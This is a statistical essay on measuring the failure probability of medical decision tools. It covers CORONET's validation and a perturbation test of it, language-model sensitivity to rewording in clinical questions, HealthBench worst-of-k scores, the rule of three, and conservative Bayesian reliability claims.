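Wysocki, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *An International Comparison of Presentation, Outcomes and CORONET Predictive Score Performance*, examined whether CORONET still worked as the virus, vaccines and treatments changed. They collected data on 1,968 patients from three waves and calculated scores for 360 of them whose records were complete enough and whose data Lee and colleagues had not used to build the model.

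| | Wave 1 (early 2020) | Wave 2 (Alpha) | Wave 4 (Omicron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a CORONET score | 258 | 48 | 54 |
| AUC for admission | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Share of patients needing oxygen or dying whom the tool would admit | 94% | 89% | 89% |
| Share of all patients discharged within 24 hours | 23.5% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Share of all patients who died of COVID-19 | 26.4% | 13.1% | 0% |

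(The text of the paper also gives an AUC of 0.88 for death in the Omicron wave. Since none of those patients died, this must be the AUC for needing oxygen, as the caption of the corresponding graph indicates.)

Wysocki and colleagues conclude that the tool performed well in all three waves, but the samples from the later waves are too small to support much confidence in this. In the Omicron wave, 18 patients needed oxygen. If all 18 had a score, a sensitivity of 89% means the tool would have sent two of them home. With two failures in 18 patients, the exact 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure is 1.4% to 35%.

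The failure probability can also change while the AUC stays the same, because the AUC does not depend on how many patients fall into each group. If the sensitivity had stayed at 85% and the specificity at 56% throughout, the share of patients for whom the tool disagreed with the hospital would still have risen from about 22% in wave 1 to 27% in the Omicron wave, because hospitals were sending more patients home and the tool is worse at recognizing those patients.

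Scores did not differ significantly between the waves, but deaths fell from about one patient in four to none. Wysocki and colleagues point to vaccination and the wider use of steroids. Among patients with treatment data, doctors gave steroids to 40% of those on oxygen in wave 1 and 94% in the Omicron wave. A score of 2.5 could therefore still identify one of the sickest patients in the department while greatly overstating that patient's risk of death. CORONET's home page warns that the model does not take new treatments into account.

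### The reliability test on CORONET

Dong and colleagues tested the effect of disturbing a patient's measurements, which none of these tests did. In an appendix to their paper, they applied their reliability assessment model to what they describe as the CORONET model, a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. They estimated the pmi for a range of disturbance radii and found that it rose with the radius. Their estimates agreed with those from simple Monte Carlo with 100,000 samples, and they report that their method made rare failures much easier to find when the radius was tiny.

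Dong and colleagues present the results only as two graphs. They give no pmi in the text for any radius, and no confidence bound. They also do not explain what a radius means in clinical units or why one radius should matter more to a hospital than another.

Agreement with simple Monte Carlo is a good check on the calculation when failures are common. But if the failure probability is one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that 100,000 samples contain no failures. Simple Monte Carlo therefore cannot confirm the new method's estimates at the tiny radii where it is supposed to be better.

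An exact calculation was probably feasible, and it would have tested both methods at every radius. The trees in the published forest are at most six levels deep, so each has at most 64 leaves, which is few enough for that calculation.

The remark about rare failures at tiny radii suggests that Dong and colleagues counted a failure when the tree's output differed from its own prediction for a nearby input, rather than when its recommendation was wrong for the patient. The published tool disagrees with the hospital's decision for about 20% of patients even when their records are unaltered. If wrong recommendations counted as failures, they would be common even at a radius of zero, unless the tree was far more accurate than the published tool, which seems less likely. If the test did compare the tree's outputs with its own predictions, the graphs show how easily the output changes and have little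 to do with whether the patients needed a bed.

### Was it the same model?

The tree that Dong and colleagues tested does not match the published tool. They cite the 2022 paper, in which Lee and colleagues describe a random forest with ten inputs and a continuous score. The tree does not match an older version either, which had cut-offs of 1.05 and 1.8. In *Establishment of CORONET; COVID-19 Risk in Oncology Evaluation Tool*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2020) also chose a random forest, after comparing it with logistic regression on patients from 12 British hospitals. A 2021 review, *COVID-19 and Its Impact on Upper Gastrointestinal (GI) Cancer Management*, mentions logistic regression and random forests but no single tree.

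The three outputs plausibly correspond to discharge, admission and severe disease, the three ranges into which two cut-offs divide the score. The eleventh input has no plausible explanation. The tested tree may be a simplified copy of the forest or a separate model trained on similar data.

A forest and a single tree can react differently to the same small error in a patient's data. A tree may split patients at a CRP of exactly 57 because that suited its training data, so a small error can move a patient with a CRP of 56 to a different leaf. In a forest, a hundred trees may place that split anywhere from 45 to 75, so the same error changes their average only slightly. The forest's recommendation still switches abruptly when the average reaches 1.0, so a small error can change the recommendation for a patient with a score of 0.99. But the patients near this threshold are not the same ones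 who are near a split in the tree. A figure for the tree can therefore be too high or too low for the forest, and shouldn't be quoted as the reliability of the tool that doctors use.

### What a radius means for CORONET's inputs

The published inputs also show why the lack of a clinical basis for the radius is a serious gap. An evaluator could, for example, set the radius for each input at 5% of its interquartile range, which spans the middle half of patients' values.

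| Input | Middle half of patients | Disturbance at 5% | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 17.4 to 127.6 mg/L | ±5.5 mg/L | About 32% of a value of 17.4, but only 4% of a value of 127.6 |
| Albumin | 28 to 40 g/L | ±0.6 g/L | Says nothing about a laboratory that consistently reads high |
| NEWS2 | 1 to 5 points | ±0.2 points | Scores are whole numbers, so a real error is at least one point |
| Other illnesses | 1 to 3 | ±0.1 | A real error is to leave one out |

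The test would therefore never simulate a realistic error in NEWS2, the most important input. A larger radius of 0.6 points would move some patients with a score of 2 across a split at 2.5, but only to scores such as 2.6, which a nurse could not record because NEWS2 scores are whole numbers.

The ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes causes another problem, because it is calculated from two other inputs. A patient with a neutrophil count of 4.0 and a lymphocyte count of 0.8 has a ratio of 5.0. If errors change these counts to 4.4 and 0.72, the ratio becomes 6.1. An evaluator who adds errors to all three inputs independently might combine those counts with a ratio of 4.5. Some of the failures would then occur on arithmetically impossible records.

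A more useful test would run the published forest many times on each patient. Each run would add errors drawn from laboratory data to the blood results, recalculate the ratio from the altered counts, and occasionally change NEWS2 by a whole point or leave out an illness. Running it 10,000 times for each of the 920 patients would take about nine million runs, which simple Monte Carlo can handle. The evaluator could then report how often an error changes the recommendation and, separately, how often it leads to sending home someone who later needed oxygen. The simulation by Campagner and colleagues came close to the first of these measurements.

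### When the input is text

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no natural radius. Their input is a description of the patient in words, and the disturbance is a different description of the same patient. They can also answer the same question differently when asked again, because they usually choose their words partly at random.

In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered realistic clinical texts in ways that should not affect the medical decision, and compared the effects on male and female patients. They found that non-clinical information influenced the models' clinical decisions. Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test such models on medical exam questions, but people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. In the terms used for CORONET, the test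 questions do not follow the operational profile.

A model may be right to change its answer when a case is altered, so *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares models with clinicians who read the same altered cases. It covers changes to the patient's gender, the style of writing and the format, such as turning a case into a summary. A summary may obscure or understate some of the clinical facts. If clinicians also change their treatment after reading it, the alteration was probably not harmless, whereas the model is more likely to be at fault if it alone changes. The comparison doesn't establish which treatment was right, because clinicians can share a bias.

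*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) applies a similar idea to drug side effects. The researchers took cases from the US Food and Drug Administration's database of adverse events and asked ChatGPT-4o and a smaller medical model to predict such events for patients who differed in details such as education and marital status. They treat these details as clinically irrelevant, so they count any consistent difference in the predictions against the model. The test depends on this assumption, but education, for example, could affect whether a patient takes a drug as prescribed.

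Earlier conversation can also act as a disturbance. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested four models by asking them to divide a scarce medical resource between two people, then repeating the scenario with one added sentence about the patients. The model could see its previous answer in some trials but not in others. The paper concludes that whether models can see their previous answer affects how they respond to the new facts. A failure probability measured only in fresh conversations may therefore not apply when a doctor asks follow-up questions.

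### Rewording a question and repeating it

An evaluator can easily confuse the randomness in a model's answers with its sensitivity to wording. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer half the time for one in five ways of describing a patient, and always gives the right answer for the rest. The local failure probability is 10%, but an evaluator who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times has an 80% chance of seeing no failures and a 20% chance of seeing about 50.

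Spreading the runs over many wordings makes the estimate more precise. In a test of 100 runs, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 6.7 percentage points with ten wordings and ten answers to each, compared with 3 points with 100 different wordings and one answer to each. An evaluator who treats the ten-wording test as 100 independent trials will report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

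Testing even 100 wordings does not help if they are unlike the ones patients and doctors use. Evaluators often generate the wordings with another language model, and few know how often users leave out a symptom, misspell a drug's name or mention a worry about work. Without those frequencies, the estimated probability of failure is an average over whatever wordings the evaluator chose.

### How an average hides the worst answer

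HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to write its scoring criteria. It accounts for randomness in a model's answers with a worst-of-k score, which is the lowest score among k answers to the same question, averaged over all the questions. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical language models, the best models' average HealthBench scores doubled within a year, but their performance was a third lower in the worst case. They were particularly unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

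Two models can have the same average score even if one is much less consistent. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 60 out of 100 on every answer has the same average as one that scores 70 on 80% of its answers and 20 on the rest.

| Answers per question (k) | Steady model, worst of k | Uneven model, average worst of k | Chance that the uneven model gives at least one answer scoring 20 |
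|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 20% |
| 2 | 60 | 52 | 36% |
| 5 | 60 | 36 | 67% |
| 10 | 60 | 25 | 89% |

A patient who asks the uneven model once has a 20% chance of getting a bad answer. This is the model's failure probability if a score of 20 counts as a failure, and it does not depend on k. The worst-of-k score falls as k rises because the evaluator samples more answers, so it is meaningless without k.

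The same is true of "a drop of a third". Suppose bad answers score zero, good answers all score the same, and every question has the same chance of a bad answer. A drop of a third then implies a failure probability of 9.6% if k is 5, 4.4% if k is 10, and 2.7% if k is 16. Real scores vary more gradually, so a drop of a third could also come from many slightly weaker answers and no dangerous ones.

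Worst-of-k scores also don't show which errors a model makes every time. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of failing on any question, while another always fails on the same 2% of questions and never on the rest. Both have an average failure probability of 2%. With ten answers per question, the first model fails at least once on 18% of the questions and the second on only 2%, so the second looks far better. But a doctor could catch many of the first model's errors by asking again, and none of the second's. A hospital would want the average, the worst-of-k score and a list of the questions that the model always gets wrong.

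### Which results amount to a failure probability

The studies differ in how much a hospital could do with their results.

| Study | What varied | What the researchers measured | Is it a failure probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Patients and countries | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC | Readers can calculate one for undisturbed records |
| Wysocki and colleagues | Pandemic waves | AUC, share of severe cases that the tool would admit | Only for severe cases, and from few patients |
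| Dong and colleagues, on CORONET | Disturbance radius | pmi | Yes, but only as a graph, for a tree that may not be the tool |
| *The MedPerturb Dataset* | Gender, style and format | Treatment choices of models and clinicians | It concerns changed choices more than wrong ones |
| HealthBench | Repeated answers | Average and worst scores | Not until someone decides which score counts as a failure |

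*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) comes closest to reporting a failure probability with an interval. The researchers varied the wording of medical exam questions, added incorrect claims that sounded authoritative, and removed details such as the patient's history. They report each model's accuracy on each version, with 95% confidence intervals. One minus the accuracy is the failure probability for that version, but only for exam questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell more when the past medical history was missing. Google has replaced that model several times since, so the method is now more useful than the results.

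Comparing a model's accuracy on two versions of the same questions can make it look more stable than it is. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in their original wording and 780 right after rewording. Accuracy drops by 2 percentage points, and the confidence intervals, roughly 77.5% to 82.5% and 75.4% to 80.6%, overlap. Two very different models could produce this result.

| | Model A | Model B |
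|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 0 | 100 |
| Drop in accuracy | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the drop | 1.1 to 2.9 points | −0.9 to 4.9 points |
| Answers that went from right to wrong or back | 2% | 22% |

For more than one patient in five, whether Model B is right depends on how the question is worded. Its drop in accuracy is not statistically significant, however, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy might call it robust. Model A's drop is significant, although rewording affects only one patient in 50. To tell the two apart, researchers have to publish how the answer to each question changed.

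## What rare failures and failure-free tests can show

CORONET made 28 dangerous errors in 920 patients, enough to estimate how often it makes them. Suppose a better tool makes no dangerous errors in a test of 1,000 patients. Its observed failure rate is zero, but a tool that fails on one patient in 2,000 has a 61% chance of producing the same result. The evaluator could report any of the following figures.

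| Figure from 1,000 cases without a failure | Failure probability | Failures this implies in 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0 | 0 |
| Mean with a Jeffreys prior | about 0.0005 | 2.5 |
| Mean with a uniform prior | about 0.001 | 5 |
| 95% upper confidence bound | about 0.003 | 15 |

The two means come from Bayesian statistics. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the failure probability before the test. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the values that make the test result more likely, producing the posterior. A uniform prior treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, while a Jeffreys prior favours values close to 0 or 1. After r failures in n cases, the posterior mean is (r + 1)/(n + 2) with the uniform prior and (r + ½)/(n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior.

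Statisticians use both priors to express a lack of knowledge, yet after a failure-free test one mean is twice the other. With 49 failures in 1,000 cases, the choice of prior would hardly matter, since both means would be between 4.9% and 5.0%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different noninformative priors can lead to conflicting decisions. Suppose an old tool failed 5 times in 10,000 cases and a new one has not failed in 1,000. The old tool has the lower expected failure probability under a uniform prior (0.06% against 0.10%), but the new tool has the lower one under a Jeffreys prior (0.050% against 0.055%). A hospital that chose between the tools by expected failure probability would be relying on a choice of prior that the data cannot settle.

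### The rule of three

The upper bound does not need a prior. If a tool fails with probability p on each independent case, the probability of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a particular complication. At 30 cases the rule gives 10%, close to the exact bound of 9.5%, but at 10 cases it gives 30%, well above the exact 25.9%.

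For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard engineering example, in which 4,602 failure-free demands support 99% confidence in a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. It also lists the calculation's assumptions, including that the test cases follow the operational profile and that the evaluator recognizes every failure.

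When failures do occur, the exact bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to r

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. The sum is the probability of seeing r failures or fewer. The table compares the exact bound for 1,000 cases with the approximation that adds 1.645 standard deviations to the observed rate.

| Failures in 1,000 cases | Observed rate | Approximate 95% bound | Exact 95% bound |
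|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.30% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.43% | 0.63% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.87% | 1.05% |
| 49 | 4.9% | 6.0% | 6.2% |

The approximation is adequate for 49 failures but dangerous for none or one. With one failure, its bound is lower than the exact method's bound with no failures.

A failure-free test supports much weaker claims about small groups of patients. If 5% of the 1,000 patients are on a treatment that distorts blood counts, the test includes only 50 such patients, and the bound for that group is 5.8%. For a group that makes up 1% of patients, the bound is 26%. Machine learning makes the problem worse because training tends to sacrifice performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this is one reason current machine learning components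 fall short of the standards for safety-critical systems.

Combining upper bounds can mislead an evaluator. Suppose a hospital uses three tools in sequence, and each has passed its own test of 1,000 cases without a failure. Adding the three 95% upper bounds gives 0.9%. But if the three failure probabilities added up to 0.9%, the chance of three clean tests would be only about 1 in 8,000, so 0.9% is far more pessimistic than a 95% bound on the total should be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises this objection to the rule of three and warns that the rule can lead to incoherent comparisons between treatments. An evaluator can use a bound to decide whether one tool is safe enough, but needs the whole posterior distribution and a defensible prior to choose between tools.

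### How long a failure-free test takes

A hospital that assesses 40 patients a day would need the following time to collect enough independent cases.

| 95% upper bound wanted | Cases with no failure | Time | Cases with one failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 months | 4,700 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years | 47,000 | 3.2 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 20 years | 474,000 | 32 years |

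Even a good tool can fail such a test. A tool with a true failure probability of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than a target of 1 in 10,000, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 cases. A developer who plans for exactly 30,000 cases may therefore need more.

After a failure, the developer may want to correct the tool and restart the count. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes an earlier result by Littlewood and Wright showing that this is less cautious than it looks. Suppose the target requires 4,602 failure-free cases and the tool fails on case 100. Restarting would bring the total to 4,702 cases. If the evaluator instead keeps the failure in the count and assumes that the correction changed nothing, the total is about 9,200. Even that may be too few for a retrained model,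 which could have become worse on patients it used to get right.

Hospitals can pool their cases. A hundred hospitals with 40 patients a day each would collect 30,000 cases in about a week. The bound would then apply to the average failure probability across the hospitals, and a hospital with unusual patients could have a much higher one. A week of cases would also miss seasonal changes.

The bound also assumes that the results are independent. If 1,000 patients come in 100 clusters of ten, and the tool gets each cluster either entirely right or entirely wrong, the evaluator has only 100 independent results, and the bound is 3% rather than 0.3%.

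A test can be shorter if it uses more information from each case than whether the output was right. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) also use the score that a classifier compares with its threshold. They assume that the scores in a class follow a normal distribution, estimate its mean and spread, and calculate the share of the distribution on the wrong side of the threshold, allowing for error in the estimates. In a simulation with 200 test points from one class, 3% were misclassified and their upper bound on the failure probability was 7.3%. The exact binomial bound for 6 failures in 200 is about 5.8%, so assuming a normal distribution did not give a tighter bound in this simulation.

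The method is more useful when a test contains no failures, because the scores still show how close the cases came to failing. But the result then depends on the far tail of the distribution. If the scores average four standard deviations from the threshold, a normal distribution implies a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000, while one with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with ten degrees of freedom) implies about 1 in 1,700. Around a hundred scores are often too few to tell the two distributions apart. When Günther and Liggesmeyer applied the method to breast cancer data, the scores for malignant tumours passed a test of normality and those for benign tumours did not.

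### Many disturbances, few patients

Simulation seems to get around the shortage of cases. An evaluator could alter each of 200 patients' records 100,000 times and obtain 20 million runs in far less time than it takes to recruit another 200 patients. If no run fails, the rule of three appears to give an upper bound of 3 in 20 million on the probability of failure.

That bound would be valid for 20 million independent patients, but the runs cover only 200. For each of them, 100,000 disturbances without a failure give a 95% bound of 0.003% on the local failure probability. The runs give no information about patients outside the sample.

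The evaluator can still put an upper limit on the share of all patients whose local failure probability is high enough for the test to have exposed it. With 200 patients sampled, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5%. The test therefore does not rule out a tool that fails on every disturbed record of one patient in 70. Raising the number of disturbances to a billion per patient would leave the limit at 1.5%, while testing 3,000 patients without a failure would lower it to 0.1%.

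The same limit applies when the test does find failures. Suppose 1% of patients have a local failure probability of 50% and the rest have zero, so the average is 0.5%. With 200 patients, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes nobody from the vulnerable group, and the estimate is then zero. Across repeated samples, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points, and almost all of it comes from which patients happened to be included:

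variance of the estimate = (variance between patients) / m + (average variance within a patient) / (mk)

Here m is the number of patients and k is the number of disturbances per patient. Increasing k reduces only the second term, so a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many patients as possible, as with the wordings of a question.

The faster sampling methods used to estimate the failure probability around one patient also reduce only the second term, so they do not change this. Their proper use is to find patients for whom the tool is fragile. A single failure under a realistic disturbance can justify rejecting a tool, even though millions of successes on the same 200 patients cannot show that it is safe.

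An evaluator could go further and generate artificial patients. The sample can then be as large as the computer allows, but the result describes the generated patients, and someone still has to supply the right recommendation for each. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible for software in general. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the method of judging the outputs can be trusted.

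### The classic argument about very high reliability

The admission tool's figures are modest compared with those in other industries. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. Engineers would expect to run one copy for 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure, and one failure gives a very imprecise estimate of the failure probability.

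Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what an observer should expect after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge, there is a 50% chance that the system will run for as long again before it fails. The equivalent for patients, with a uniform prior, is:

P(no failure in the next m cases, given none in the last n) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 patients without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures is 50%. The chance of no failures in a year of 5,000 patients is about 17%.

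Finding and correcting faults does not avoid the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early. Later faults take longer to find, and correcting them improves reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this pattern for six programs and calculated that removing the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

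They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently, and it matters for medicine. Flight software may receive ten inputs per second, so a billion failure-free seconds are hard to compress into a shorter test. A system that receives one input a day can process years of inputs in minutes. At 0.1 seconds per test, their figure of 1.14 million years falls to 1.3 years for such a system. An admission tool also receives inputs infrequently. At the same speed, it could process 300,000 past patients in a little over eight hours, while one hospital would need 20 years to see that many.

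Butler and Finelli add that the tester must determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. This is the main obstacle for the admission tool, because testing it requires patients with known outcomes. CORONET's developers had 920 such patients, and even with no dangerous errors among them, the upper bound would have been 0.33%. Even a large archive is useful only if its patients resemble those the hospital will see and the developer did not use them to train the tool.

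Some later writers thought the argument set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had proposed no such number. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers can realistically collect. They also rejected the idea that engineers should give up on probabilities and certify systems by good practice alone, because the uncertainty remains even if no one quantifies it.

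The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain shows the practical effect of such a limit. As Bishop and colleagues describe, the reactor's protection software was originally required to have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10,000 on demand. Experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence that the software met this requirement. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Testing after the reactor was licensed supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

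By this argument, tests can still detect a clinical tool's ordinary errors. For example, a few hundred well-chosen patients can show that a tool sends home too many people who need oxygen. Rare, severe failures are harder to test for. A hospital might want their probability to be 1 in 10,000 or less, though what level is acceptable is a separate decision.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone is too slow, the evaluator can bring in other evidence through the prior. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate the danger of this with a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They ask what prior belief would lead an observer to conclude that it has an even chance of running for another million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer gave it a 46% chance before the test, so the test raised the figure only to 50% and nearly all the confidence came from the prior.

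Conservative Bayesian inference is the main attempt to use prior evidence without assuming too much. The evaluator states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, such as "we are 90% confident that the failure probability is below this value". Many priors fit these beliefs, so the method updates all of them with the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

Before any testing, that conservative answer can be much worse than experts expect. Suppose experts are 99% confident that a tool's failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 and say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% is the chance that the tool fails every time. The probability of a failure on the next patient is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. Bishop and colleagues say this conservatism is "very unforgiving" until a long period of failure-free operation supplements the prior.

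After 1,000 patients without a failure, a tool that always fails has been ruled out, and the worst-case probability of failure drops to about 1 in 73,000. The test alone could not support a claim nearly that strong, because it only rules out the worst possibilities. The rest of the support comes from the experts' 99% confidence.

A hospital might instead want to be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most b = 1 in 10,000. ("Confident" here describes a degree of belief, unlike the confidence bounds above, which describe repeated tests.) Suppose its only prior claim is a confidence of θ that the failure probability is at most ε = 1 in 100,000. After n failure-free cases, its least favourable confidence in the target is:

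θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The formula assumes the distribution of belief that gives the lowest confidence after testing. It puts all the favourable belief at exactly 1 in 100,000, the highest failure probability that the claim allows, and all the rest just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable tool is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. If θ is 50%, 10,000 failure-free cases raise the hospital's confidence in the target to 71%, and about 32,700 raise it to 95%.

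| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000 | Failure-free cases needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Time at 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83,800 | 5.7 years |
| 10% | 57,100 | 3.9 years |
| 50% | 32,700 | 2.2 years |
| 90% | 8,300 | 7 months |
| 95% | 0 | none |

The same test data can therefore be enough for one evaluator and far too little for another. The prior claim reduces the number of test cases below the 30,000 required by the rule of three only if the hospital is more than about 50% confident in the claim.

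The failure probability the hospital claims matters as much as its confidence in that claim. If it is 50% confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 20,000, instead of 1 in 100,000, it needs 58,900 cases. If it is 50% confident only that the system meets the target, no number of successes will help, because the least favourable prior can put half the belief at the target and half just above it, and no test can distinguish the two.

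Under the least favourable prior, a single failure removes all the evaluator's confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, and later successes cannot restore it. This is because the prior places all of that confidence on a failure probability of exactly zero, which one failure rules out. Salako and Muhammad find the same effect when predicting future successes. They consider the objection that this is too conservative misguided, because the result reflects how little the evaluator was prepared to claim. To learn anything after a failure, the evaluator also needs evidence that the tool is very reliable but not perfect.

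A comparison with an ordinary uniform prior shows how much an unexamined assumption can contribute to the result. The requirement is a 99% chance that the next 46 cases will all succeed. In the conservative version, the evaluator keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability: up to 1 in a million, from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000.

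| Failures seen | Total cases needed, uniform prior | Total cases needed, conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When testing finds no failures, the conservative version needs ten times as many cases. The two evaluators agree on all three probabilities, so the whole difference comes from the smooth shape of the uniform prior within each range, and neither evaluator has any evidence for that shape.

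### Where a prior claim could come from

The developer's record is an obvious source for θ. If four earlier tools all met the target, a uniform prior on the developer's success rate would give a fifth tool a 5/6, or 83%, chance of meeting it too. Using 83% as θ in the formula would cut the test to about 14,800 cases. But this requires knowing that the four earlier tools had failure probabilities below 1 in 100,000, and by the rule of three, showing that takes about 300,000 failure-free cases for each tool. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this kind of calculation optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that affect its reliability.

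In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider claims that engineers often make in licensing, such as that a system is "proven in use" elsewhere or is at least as good as the one it replaces. A hospital could make such a claim about a tool that has run for years at a similar hospital. The argument is weaker for a new version of a model, because retraining can improve average performance while introducing new errors.

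Dong and colleagues propose using their reliability assessment model as a source of prior knowledge for Bayesian claims. This is reasonable because local tests on many patients contain information that a count of failures leaves out. But the model's upper bound can fall well below the test error, and an evaluator who used such a bound as a confident prior claim would start with a belief that contradicts the ordinary test data.

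Prior beliefs about whether test results are independent also matter. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the conservative method to tests whose results may be correlated. The evaluator adds beliefs about how likely it is that successes tend to follow successes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the prior evidence is weak, additional failure-free runs can eventually reduce confidence in the target. A slightly worse system would also produce a long run of successes if its successes came in streaks, and a cautious evaluator who cannot rule out that explanation has to give it more weight as the run grows. Such streaks are likely when tests are repeated on the same patients or use patients from a single outbreak.

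## When the estimate's own assumptions are wrong

A confidence bound accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility of an unrealistic disturbance model or a mistake in the code. The chance of such errors often makes little difference for a tool that fails on 5% of patients, but it can make up nearly all of the risk when a tool's estimated failure probability is one in a million.

### A failure probability of 10⁻¹⁹

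Dong and colleagues report local failure probabilities for single images as well as the pmi. They estimate that their ordinary classifier gets a disturbed copy of one MNIST digit wrong with probability 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. At that rate, a computer that tried a billion disturbed copies every second would take 54 years on average to find one the classifier gets wrong. The same classifier gets about one in 43 undisturbed test digits wrong.

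The tiny reported estimate applies to one kind of disturbance, in which each of the 784 pixels changes independently by a random amount of up to 0.3. A failure probably requires many pixels to change in a particular pattern, which independent noise almost never produces. A smudge or a thicker pen changes neighbouring pixels together, so it could produce such a pattern far more often. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that real disturbances behave this way, and that if they do, they cause a failure one time in 1,000. That possibility alone adds 10⁻⁹ to the failure probability, more than a billion times the reported estimate.

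Dong and colleagues also ran DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it, on the same digit. It found a failure at a distance of 0.3151. If this distance and the radius of 0.3 use the same measure, the failure lies just outside the box of disturbances. A formal verification tool, AI2, could not prove that the box was free of failures.

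Very small estimates are also sensitive to mistakes about the size of the errors. A failure probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ corresponds to a Gaussian error exceeding about 8.8 standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the laboratory believes, that probability rises to about 10⁻¹³, or 170,000 times as high. For the patient whose marker is 95, the same mistake raises the failure probability only from 14.6% to 19.0%.

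### Adding the chance that the analysis is wrong

An evaluator can include such doubts by averaging over two cases:

overall failure probability = (1 − d)p + dq

Let p be the failure probability that the analysis gives, d the chance that the analysis is wrong, and q the failure probability if it is wrong. With p = one in a million, d = 1% and q = 5%, the overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 1 in 2,000. Almost all of this comes from the second term. A better simulation that lowered p to one in a billion would leave the overall probability at about 1 in 2,000, whereas halving d would reduce it to about 1 in 4,000.

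*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) developed this argument for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and particle physics accidents. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure is the probability only if the report's own argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

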